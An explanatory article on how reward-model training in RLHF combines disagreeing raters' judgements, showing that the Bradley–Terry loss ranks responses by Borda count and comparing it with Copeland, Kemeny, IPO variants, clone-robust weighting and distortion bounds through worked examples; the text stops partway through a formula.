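# Borda count and approval voting as ways to pool many raters' preferences into one reward for training AI

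## What does it mean to pool raters' preferences into one reward?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. At that stage it may answer questions badly and produce harmful or repetitive text, so developers train it further, which is known as fine-tuning. For much of this work they rely on raters, people who read the model's responses and judge them. The best-known way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns them into a numerical reward and trains the model to produce high-reward responses more often.

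Raters often disagree, but the reward is one number per response, so some procedure must combine their judgements. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide when their members want different things, offers many such procedures. Borda count gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. Approval voting counts how many people find each option acceptable. Both come from elections, and either could in principle supply the reward.

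### From judgements to a fine-tuned model

Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's question. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they optimise the language model against the reward model. They use the language model from the first step as the reference model, against which they measure any change from later training.

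To collect preferences, developers start with a prompt and a handful of responses, usually sampled from a model. A rater can pick the better of two responses, rank them all, score each one on a scale, or give each a yes or a no. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) also suggest free-form comments, which a language model could translate into formal preferences. Most reward-model training uses pairwise choices. Developers often break a ranking into the pairs it implies, so one ranking of four responses yields six comparisons.

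*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI, is an example of the preferences to be pooled. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each ranked four responses per prompt, for up to 20 prompts on which people's values were likely to matter. They also rated and wrote criteria for a good response. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the criteria with positive average ratings included leaving out moral or religious commentary and including the relevant Islamic context, although no response can fully do both.

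The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. To fit it, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which response x beats response y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every response's reward changes nothing. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is a sum over all the comparisons in the data:

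loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)))).

Each term is close to zero when the preferred response has a much higher reward, and large when the rewards put the two responses in the wrong order. Minimising the sum chooses the rewards that make the observed judgements most probable. When developers fit one reward model to all raters' comparisons together, its output is the pooled reward. The sum has one term for each comparison, regardless of who made it, so a rater who judges two hundred pairs has ten times the weight of a rater who judges twenty.

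In the last step, developers adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they move apart. The penalty keeps the new model from drifting too far in pursuit of a reward model that is only an approximation. If the optimisation succeeds perfectly, the new probability of a response y is proportional to

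(reference probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β).

A small β therefore means strong optimisation, though some papers use β for the inverse, in which case a large β means strong optimisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same result without a separate reward model, by fitting the language model directly to the comparisons. This does not resolve the disagreement among raters, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO comes with no "theory of whose preferences count".

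### Mistakes and real disagreements

Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward exists and that raters' judgements reflect it, apart from noise. This assumption is sensible for a prompt about the boiling point of water, where a rater who disagrees with the others has probably made a mistake, but much less sensible for a prompt about polygyny.

The arithmetic is the same whether raters make mistakes or actually disagree. Suppose five raters compare responses x and y, and three prefer y. With no other data, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when y's reward exceeds x's by log(3/2), about 0.41, because σ(0.41) is 0.6. That gap could equally come from five raters who all prefer y but choose x by mistake 40% of the time, or from two who firmly want x and three who firmly want y. Recruiting more raters helps in the first case, since the errors tend to cancel,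 but in the second it only measures the split more exactly.

Fine-tuning can then turn a modest majority into a near-total one. If the reference model gives x and y equal probability and β = 1, the ideal fine-tuned model gives y 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) cites β = 0.1 as the default value in the original DPO paper. With that value, the model gives y 98% of the time. A developer who believes y is correct should be pleased with this. But if the two dissenting raters really preferred x, two-fifths of the group have almost no influence on what the model does.

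*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes reward modelling under real disagreement as a form of preference aggregation that settles trade-offs between competing values without showing how. It is also an estimation problem, because raters get tired and misread things. On factual questions, there are good reasons to expect a diverse group to do better than a narrow one. When raters split 60–40, the loss function cannot separate disagreement caused by error from disagreement about values.

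A common statistical fix, described in the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is to give each rater a separate reliability parameter, so that a careful rater's choices follow the hidden reward more closely than a careless one's. This doesn't solve the problem either, because these models still assume that all raters share one reward. Some methods do let rewards differ between people, but according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most RLHF methods still assume a single underlying reward and in effect treat disagreement as noise.

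### Five raters and three responses

A small example shows that the choice of procedure matters. It is adapted from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), which used five people and three colours. Here, five raters rank three responses to a question about whether universal basic income would help the economy. Response A sets out the arguments on both sides, B argues for one side, and C declines to answer. Two raters dislike one-sided answers so much that they would rather have no answer, so they rank A first, C second and B last. The other three want a clear position and rank B first, A second and C last. All five report their preferences honestly.

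| Response | Points from each of the two raters (A, C, B) | Points from each of the three raters (B, A, C) | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under Borda count, a response scores one point for every other response that a rater ranks below it, and the points add up across raters. A wins with 7 points, ahead of B with 6 and C with 2. Dividing a response's score by its number of comparisons gives its win rate. Five raters each compare A with two other responses, and A wins seven of those ten comparisons. Averaging the places that raters give each response leads to the same order (1.6 for A, 1.8 for B, 2.6 for C). Hitzig and colleagues averaged places in a follow-up study to get one crowd ranking to test their scores against, so in effect they used Borda count. Under ideal conditions, ordinary reward-model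 training also puts responses in Borda order.

There is also a strong case for B because it is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others in head-to-head comparisons. B beats both A and C by three raters to two. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner, because a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and another C to A. The Copeland rule can still be used in such cases, since it ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, it puts B first with two wins, A second with one and C last with none.

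The two rules treat the size of a victory differently. All five raters prefer A to C, and Borda count counts all five preferences in A's favor. The Copeland rule counts them as one win, the same as B's narrow win over C. Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began this debate in eighteenth-century France, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes it as still unsettled. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, calls the choice of method "itself a value judgment", which seems right. Someone who wants the model to give answers that few people rank last has a reason to pick A, and someone who thinks a majority should get its way has a reason to pick B.

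In approval voting, each rater marks any number of responses as acceptable, and a response's score is the number of marks it receives. The five rankings do not determine an approval winner because they do not show which responses each rater finds acceptable. A rater who ranks B over A over C might mark only B, or both B and A.

Two properties help in comparing such rules. One is monotonicity, which means that moving a response up in a rater's ranking, with everything else unchanged, never lowers its chance of being chosen. Instant-runoff voting, which several countries use for public elections, violates it. A language model assigns probabilities to responses rather than picking a single winner, so Holliday and colleagues require that if a rater moves a response up, the fine-tuned model must not become less likely to give it.

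A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Borda count is not strategyproof. In the example, the three raters who want B have a motive to rank A lower than they honestly would.

### How training differs from an election

The example resembles an election, with a short list of options and a full ranking from everyone. Real training data rarely look like that. Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe the differences in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. Elections have a fixed set of candidates, but the possible prompts and responses are unlimited. Each rater sees a small sample of them, and only a few raters judge each response. An election also ends once somebody has won, while a reward model must go on to score responses that no rater has seen.

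Halpern and colleagues separate three kinds of extrapolation: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to the wider population of users. An election with a proper electoral roll doesn't require the third kind. Even a fair rule for pooling preferences gives an unrepresentative result if the raters are unrepresentative. Developers have recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, and Conitzer and colleagues argue that the choice of raters deserves much more thought than it has received.

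It is unclear what the candidates are. Conitzer and colleagues consider treating every possible setting of the network's weights as an option, which nobody could evaluate. They also consider using probability distributions over responses as the options, which would suit questions where always giving the same answer seems unfair. In practice, raters choose among a few sampled responses. These may be too alike to reveal what people disagree about, and no voting rule can recover a preference for an option raters were never shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models did.

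The reference model is another input that elections lack. Holliday and colleagues treat each training method as a voting rule that takes in the raters' preferences and the reference model's probabilities and returns new probabilities. The reference model can affect the result more than the votes do. In the earlier comparison, three of five raters prefer y. If the reference model gives y 10% of the time and x 90%, the fine-tuned model with β = 1 still gives y only 14% of the time.

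Some parts of voting theory carry over to reward modeling better than others. Dai and Fleisig see no clear translation for the requirement that a majority's first choice must win, since a reward model does not pick winners. They also consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are so many options and the outcome is a set of scores. Conitzer and colleagues are more worried about it, because a rater who expects others to like a response can give it a falsely low score to lower the average.

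Most formal results leave out generalisation. Holliday and colleagues study one prompt at a time with a fixed list of responses, and ignore that training on x and y can also shift the probability of a similar response z. They reason that if a method gives bad results even in this simple setting, the fault must lie in how it combines preferences. The CoVal data suit this analysis unusually well, with 1,399 prompts, four responses to each and about 17 raters per prompt. However, a rule that handles four ranked responses perfectly can still lead to a poor reward for a fifth, unranked response.

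## Does ordinary reward-model training already use Borda count?

The Bradley–Terry loss behaves like a voting rule, though nobody designed it as one. If the reward model can give each response any reward, and the data cover every pair of responses well enough, the rewards that minimise the loss rank the responses by their Borda scores. This holds even if the raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model at all and disagree as firmly as the five raters in the example.

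### The theorem and its proof

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Take a single prompt, and let P(y beats z) be the share of raters who prefer response y to response z. Let D(z) be the chance of drawing z when developers sample responses for comparison. The Borda score of y is its average win rate against a randomly drawn opponent:

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) × P(y beats z).

The sum runs over all responses z, including y itself, which counts as a tie, or half a win. When every response is equally likely to come up, this ranks responses in the same order as counting points, because the tie adds the same amount to every score. The theorem is that if the rewards r minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, then r(y) > r(z) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(z).

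The proof starts with one pair. Write d for the reward gap r(y) − r(z), and P for the share of raters who prefer y. Each judgement in favour of y costs −log σ(d), and each judgement in favour of z costs −log σ(−d), so the average cost is

−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log σ(−d).

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log σ(−d) is −σ(d). The derivative of the cost is therefore

−P(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − P)σ(d) = σ(d) − P,

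which is the win rate that the rewards predict minus the actual win rate.

Now raise r(y) slightly and leave the other rewards alone. The gap between y and every opponent grows by the same amount, so the loss changes in proportion to the sum of these differences, each weighted by D(z). At the minimum this sum must be zero, which means that

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)).

In other words, the predicted win rates of each response average out to its actual average win rate.

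For the last step, let f(t) = Σ D(z) × σ(t − r(z)), with the fitted rewards r(z) held fixed. Since the logistic function σ is always increasing, f is too. Every response y satisfies Borda(y) = f(r(y)) with the same f, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

Ernst Zermelo published the equation in the middle of this proof in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the outcomes came from what is now called the Bradley–Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, connected the equation to elections by proving that Zermelo's ranking and Borda's coincide when every voter ranks every candidate.

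*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF and extended it to all "hidden context". This term covers anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. For example, raters compared responses for helpfulness in one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and for harmlessness in another. A reward model trained on both parts pools the two criteria by Borda count, just as it pools different raters' preferences.

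### The rewards in the example

Among the five raters, A beats C with a win rate of 1.0, A beats B with 0.4, and B beats C with 0.6. Only gaps between rewards matter, so C's reward can be 0. If all three responses are equally likely to come up, the equation from the proof gives two conditions:

σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A)) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4

σ(r(B) − r(A)) + σ(r(B)) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for A and 1.24 for B, which gives the Borda order, with A ahead of B and both well ahead of C. Putting these rewards back into the logistic function gives the fitted model's predicted win rates.

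| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| A against C | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| B against C | 0.60 | 0.78 |

A's predictions add up to 1.40 and B's to 1.20 (0.42 against A plus 0.78 against C), as the conditions require. But every prediction is off by almost 18 percentage points. The fitted model predicts that most raters prefer A to B, when in fact most prefer B to A.

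No choice of rewards could have matched all three win rates. Rewards that matched the first and third would put B above both A and C by 0.41, and so predict an even split between A and C, although all five raters prefer A. The best fit spreads the error across all three win rates and matches only each option's average win rate. If the data contained just A and B, B would lead by 0.41. Adding C gives A a lead over B of about 0.3, even though no rater changes their mind about A and B.

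The effect of that lead on the fine-tuned model depends on β. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability, the ideal fine-tuned model with β = 1 gives A 51% of the time, B 38% and C 11%. With β = 0.1, the gap between A and B, 0.305 before rounding, becomes 3.05 in the exponent, so the odds of A over B are about 21 to 1. The model then gives A 95% of the time, C less than once in five million, and B only 5%, although three of the five raters rank B first.

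DPO leads to the same probabilities, because it minimises the same loss with β × log(new probability / reference probability) in place of the reward. Holliday and colleagues tested the formula against real training by using DPO to train versions of three open language models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo, on rankings from CoVal. The resulting probabilities agreed very well with the theory.

If the reference model doesn't start with equal probabilities, the Borda order matches the order of relative changes in probability, which may differ from the final ranking. Suppose the reference model gives B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each. With β = 1, A rises to 6.9% and B to 91.6%, while C falls to 1.5%. A has gained the most relative to its starting probability, but B is still far more likely. With β = 0.1, A overtakes B, by 54% to 46%.

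### What the theorem assumes

The proof treats the win rate of every pair as known and gives each pair a weight that depends only on how often its two responses come up. Real datasets often leave pairs out, which can change the order. If nobody had compared A with C in the example, the Bradley–Terry model would fit the two remaining pairs perfectly by scoring B 0.41 above both A and C, even though every rater prefers A to C. An early proof that reward modelling can contradict the raters' majorities also relies on uneven data. Its counterexample needs some pairs to be compared more often than others, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*.

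CoVal's full rankings largely avoid this problem. Some public datasets have only two responses per prompt. Borda count and majority rule always agree about two responses, so with such data the two rules can give different results only through how the reward model generalises between prompts.

The loss must also have a minimum at finite rewards. Ford found the condition for this, which uses a graph with an arrow from x to y whenever at least one rater prefers x to y. If the arrows give a path from every response to every other, the best-fitting rewards are finite, and unique apart from an added constant. The example meets this condition. Nobody prefers C to A, but two raters prefer C to B and three prefer B to A, so there is a path from C to A. If those two raters had also ranked C last, no arrow would leave C, and the loss would keep falling as C's reward sank without limit. Holliday and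 colleagues found that 1,320 of 1,399 sets of rankings from CoVal meet the condition. For the others, adding a small penalty on the squares of the rewards ensures that a minimum exists, and the rewards still follow the Borda order. Siththaranjan and colleagues include this penalty in their version of the theorem.

The assumption that each response's score can be set independently is harder to meet. A real reward model computes all its rewards with one set of parameters, so adjusting them to improve one reward also changes others. If the model is restricted enough, training can even result in a response being ranked below one that every rater likes less.

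Borda scores also depend on who the opponents are. In the example, A owes its lead to its unanimous win over C, and this win counts for more when C comes up more often. Suppose developers sample the responses from a model that gives A and B 45% of the time each and declines to answer only 10% of the time. The scores become

Borda(A) = 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 1.0 = 0.505

Borda(B) = 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.555

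and B now has the higher reward. A leads only when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. For the same reason, near-copies of one response can change the rewards of others. The model that generates the responses therefore has an influence on the result that no rater voted for, and developers who switch to a different model for sampling may change the winner without noticing.

### A majority vote on each pair

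The proof relies on the labels being the raters' actual win rates. But developers who have several judgements of the same pair often replace them with a single majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat disagreement among raters as noise.

This small change replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule. After the majority vote, every win rate is either 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate depends only on how many majority contests it wins. The theorem then implies that the reward model ranks responses by that number. Xiao and colleagues prove this result and name the method Copeland RLHF. In the example, B now gets the highest reward.

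But a Condorcet winner never loses a majority contest, so no arrow leads back to it, Ford's condition fails, and its reward grows without limit. In practice, developers have to penalize large rewards or stop training early. With the squared penalty, the three rewards in the example come out evenly spaced, because training now treats B's win over A the same as A's win over C, although three of the five raters preferred B to A and all five preferred A to C.

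Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary training often follows the Copeland rule already. They assume that each pair is judged only once, because a second judgement would double the cost of labelling, so every win rate in the data is 1 or 0 without any vote. They prove that if one response beats all the others in such data, it receives the highest reward, and they offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice.

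The proof is sound, but the Condorcet winner in the data may not be the Condorcet winner among the raters. Suppose developers in the example draw one of the five raters at random for each pair. A always beats C. There is a 40% chance that the rater drawn for A and B prefers A, in which case A beats both rivals. B, the Condorcet winner among the raters, beats both rivals only 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same reward.

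Even this partial advantage may disappear across many prompts. The loss is a sum over labels, so if the reward model treats a large number of similar prompts alike, the sum is the same as if the loss had used the raters' actual win rates, which leads back to Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour under single labels "largely incidental" and recommend explicit majority votes wherever several raters judge each pair.

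When a single rater ranks all the responses to a prompt, both rules return that rater's ranking, so the choice between them makes no difference on that prompt.

### Getting the spacing right as well as the order

The theorem determines the order of the rewards but not the gaps between them, which matter because fine-tuning exponentiates them. The Bradley–Terry model widens the gaps when raters nearly all agree. With only two responses, a rise in the win rate from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to the reward gap, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4. Borda count would treat the two changes as equal. Adding a rater can also change the gaps so that DPO makes a response less likely even though the new rater ranked it first.

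Offline IPO (identity preference optimisation) is a relative of DPO that uses squared error in place of the logistic loss. For each pair, it compares the gap between the two responses' values of log(new probability / reference probability) with a target proportional to the win rate. Holliday and colleagues prove that when every rater gives a full ranking, and developers sample pairs and raters evenly, the optimum is a proportional form of Borda count:

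new probability of y ∝ (reference probability of y) × exp(η × Borda points of y),

where η = 1 / (β × number of responses × number of raters), with β again the strength of the penalty. This amounts to using a response's average win rate itself as the reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, whereas Bradley–Terry rewards have no upper limit, so IPO moves the model less at the same β.

In the example, A has 7 points, B has 6 and C has 2, although three of the five raters ranked B first. With β = 0.1, η is 1 / (0.1 × 3 × 5), or about 0.67. A's one-point lead over B gives it odds of about 2 to 1, compared with 21 to 1 under DPO. If the reference probabilities are equal, the model produces A 65% of the time, B 33% and C 2%.

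The number of raters appears in the formula for η, so doubling the raters while keeping the same split of opinion changes nothing. Holliday and colleagues also propose a variant called Borda-IPO, in which developers choose η themselves. A first pass through the data counts each response's points, with half a point for every tie or missing comparison. Training then minimises, summed over all pairs x and y,

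(log(π(x)/ρ(x)) − log(π(y)/ρ(y)) − η × (points of x − points of y))²,

where π is the new probability and ρ the reference probability. The optimum is proportional Borda at the chosen η, even when rankings are incomplete.

With a fixed η, the odds depend on the number of raters as well as on how they split. If η = 0.1, A's one-point lead among five raters gives it odds of only 1.1 to 1 over B. The same split among fifty raters gives a ten-point lead and odds of 2.7 to 1, and among five hundred it gives a hundred-point lead and odds of about 22,000 to 1. This scaling works better for prompts where raters disagree by mistake than for prompts where they want different things. Developers would also need to watch for prompts with more raters, since those would change the model more.

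### Choosing the loss to fit the rule

Developers could start with a voting rule and build a loss for it, rather than work out which rule an existing loss follows. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) does this for the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' pairwise judgements. In the example, five raters each judge three pairs, making fifteen judgements. The ranking B, A, C contradicts four of them and A, B, C contradicts five. All other rankings contradict more, so the Kemeny rule also puts B first.

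Counting contradictions directly doesn't work for training, because the count stays flat as rewards change and then jumps when two responses swap places. Their "soft Kemeny" loss smooths out the jump. Each judgement costs

σ(−(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)) / T),

where T is a small positive number. The cost is close to 0 if the rewards agree with the judgement and close to 1 if they don't, however large the gap is. The logistic loss, by contrast, keeps growing as a wrong gap widens. As T shrinks towards zero, the total approaches the number of contradictions, and An and colleagues prove that the best rewards approach a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest thing to one that the reward model can represent.

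Their case for the Copeland loss is weaker. They prove that for any single pair, the best reward gap favours the majority's choice. But they also show that the logistic loss has this property, and it produces Borda count once several pairs have to share the same rewards. The formula for their loss suggests the Kemeny rule instead, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements. The loss multiplies each judgement by an S-shaped function of the reward gap, so a pair on which raters agree carries more weight than one on which they are closely split. When the gaps are large enough for the curve to flatten out, minimising the loss amounts to minimising the number of contradicted judgements. Copeland and Kemeny both choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, but they can disagree when majorities form a cycle.

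An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives. They used no language model and fitted one free number per alternative. The logistic loss failed to find the Copeland winner when preferences were cyclic or nearly tied. The soft Copeland loss found it when the majorities were stable, but was erratic near ties. In a test that mixed groups with different preferences, the soft Kemeny loss always ranked the Condorcet winner first.

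These results show that the choice of loss can change the winner, but giving each response its own free score avoids the main difficulty of real reward modelling, which is scoring responses that nobody has compared. The new losses may also be harder to minimise. The logistic loss is convex in the rewards, so with free scores, training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The soft Kemeny loss is nearly flat wherever the reward gap is large, so training may not correct a pair that is in the wrong order by a wide margin.

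## Which responses does Borda count favour, and which does it pass over?

Borda count gives a response a point each time a rater prefers it to another response, so one that nearly everyone finds decent can collect more points than one that a majority loves and the rest can't stand. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support.

### Compromise and majority support

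A wins the running example this way because nobody ranks it last, while two raters rank B last. With more responses to compare, Borda count can choose one that nobody ranks first. Suppose five raters rank four answers on whether cities should ban cars from their centres.

| Answer | Points from each of three raters | Points from each of two raters | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 0 | 9 |
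| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| No | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The balanced answer wins, although three of the five raters put "yes" first and "yes" beats every other answer by three to two.

The case for this outcome is that a model serves everyone, so an answer that all five can accept may be better than one that two of them rank below a refusal. Borda count takes those last places into account because it uses whole rankings. It also never puts a response first if that response loses every majority contest. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so win rates average 50% across all responses, and a response that loses every majority contest has a win rate below 50%. For the same reason, a Condorcet winner can't come last.

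Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that this isn't enough and that a model should give the response a majority prefers. They also say that adding C, a refusal nobody ranks first, shouldn't turn B's win over A into a loss.

A defender of Borda count can answer that A gains on B from the comparisons with C only because two raters would rather have a refusal than B. That suggests these two dislike B a good deal, which a majority vote between A and B would not show. But the rankings can't confirm this, because they don't show how far apart their places are.

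Another complaint is that Borda count makes models bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the loss function, and not only because of deliberate safety training. This is plausible, but safety training or the reference model could produce the same blandness, so a bland model is weak evidence about the voting rule.

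Being bland is also not enough to win. The refusal offends few people but still comes last in both examples, because a response earns points only when raters rank it above others. Majority rule can favour bland answers too. If three equal groups each have their own favourite and all rank the same balanced answer second, that answer beats each favourite by two to one. Borda count and the Copeland rule both choose it.

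### Strong needs and mild preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which following the majority's preference seriously harms others. A company trains an AI assistant for college admissions on its customers' feedback. Some of the responses that customers compare include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer responses that leave it out, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but students who needed the information may not find out how they could afford college.

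Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and the other 20% are low-income students. Mentioning the grant lowers utility, a number for how much a person values a response, by 1 unit for each high-income customer and raises it by 20 for each low-income student. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, yet the response that mentions the grant wins only 20% of its comparisons with the same response without it. Majority rule also favours the response that leaves the grant out, so replacing Borda count with the Copeland rule wouldn't help these students.

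A comparison shows which response a rater prefers but not by how much, so the five raters' rankings are consistent with very different utilities. Suppose each rater's favourite is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0, and the two raters who favour A value C at 0.1. The three who favour B might value A at 0.9, almost as much as B, or at only 0.1.

| Value of A to the three raters who favour B | Average utility of A | Average utility of B | Average utility of C |
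|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The rankings are the same in both rows, so Borda count chooses A each time and majority rule chooses B each time. Each rule is right once. A is better on average whenever the majority values it more than a third as much as B. Borda count in effect scores A at half of B's value for each rater in the majority, because it treats the places in a ranking as equal steps.

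Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show where Borda count goes wrong. A response's Borda score is its percentile in each rater's ordering, averaged over raters. A student who needs the grant information can rank the response containing it first but no higher, however great the need.

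Borda count orders responses by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. These conditions reasonably describe careless mistakes, but they don't fit the grant example, where raters disagree mainly about one topic and their disagreement depends on income.

It isn't obvious that a model should always give more weight to stronger preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Someone may feel very strongly that a model should insult a minority, and adding up utilities would count that feeling in full. The grant example is persuasive because the students' need is legitimate as well as strong, but no voting rule takes legitimacy into account.

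Developers could try to collect more information about how strong raters' preferences are. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one is enough to identify the different types of rater and how common they are. The time a rater takes to decide may also help, since raters tend to take longer when they like two responses about equally.

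Results on real data have been modest. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports experiments on MultiPref, a dataset of judgements by 227 crowdworkers who also marked each preference as clear or slight. Response time was not a useful signal of preference strength. Using the stated strengths raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant.

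### Paraphrases that change the winner

Language models often give the same answer in many different wordings. Borda count compares each response with every other response in the sample, including rewordings of the same answer. Suppose the developers in the running example also sample three paraphrases of A. Raters don't care which version they get, so a comparison between two versions counts as half a win for each.

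| Responses in the sample | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 7 | 6 |
| The same, plus three paraphrases of A | 14.5 | 15 |
| The same, plus three paraphrases of A and one of C | 19.5 | 18 |

Each paraphrase of A added to the sample gives B three points, because three raters prefer B to it, but gives A only two and a half, so B takes the lead. Adding one reworded refusal then gives A five points and B three, which puts A back in front. The lead changes both times even though no rater has changed their mind and the sample contains no new ideas.

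Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turned this problem into a formal requirement. If developers add a response that is close enough to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all the earlier responses should barely move. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared penalty fails this test, and propose a loss that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions:

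loss = −Σ w(x) × w(y) × P(x beats y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) × Σ w(y) × r(y)².

The first sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the weights w, developers represent each response as a point in space. The point is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. The weight of a response is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the sample.

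Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with three responses at corners of a square, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy is added beside one of the responses weighted 0.375, that response's weight drops to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

The new loss ranks responses by their weighted average win rate. If the four versions of A share a weight of one third, and B and C each have one third, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.57, the same scores as before anyone added paraphrases.

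But the weights depend on how developers measure similarity. A still beats B only if C has more than a fifth of the total weight. C may get that much if the embedding places refusals far from everything else, but may not if it places them close to balanced answers, so the choice of embedding may decide the winner. Halpern and colleagues conclude that with this method, developers no longer have to find duplicates but must instead specify when two responses count as close.

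The proof assumes that raters' rewards change smoothly with distance, so that nearby responses get similar judgements. Text can violate this assumption badly, because adding the word "not" may reverse a response's meaning while hardly moving its embedding.

To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, answers about romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, answers about art did. With the weighted loss, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the averages. The experiment shows that near-duplicates can still change the rewards when a neural network is trained on the data, but not how often this matters in practice. The researchers note that ordinary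 descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly into topics. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of each pair, whereas a newly sampled response may appear in only one.

### How much average utility can a rule lose?

Comparisons can't always identify the best response. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a rule can fall short by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average utility, and a rule with a distortion of 3 may deliver only a third of it.

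In this model, each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses x over y with probability σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))). If η is close to zero, raters choose almost at random, and if it is very large, they nearly always pick the response they like better. When η is about 4.6, a rater picks a response with utility 1 over a response with utility 0 in 99% of cases.

Some noise in raters' choices is useful because it shows how strongly they prefer one response to another. The running example has two sets of utilities, and here η = 4.6. If the majority values A at 0.9, those raters often waver between A and B, and A wins 63% of all comparisons with B. If they value A at 0.1, they rarely waver, and A wins 41%. With this noise, Borda count and majority rule both choose the better response in each case. If raters always chose the response they preferred, A would win 40% in both cases.

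The information is incomplete, however, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap in utility grows. The unavoidable loss depends on

K = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

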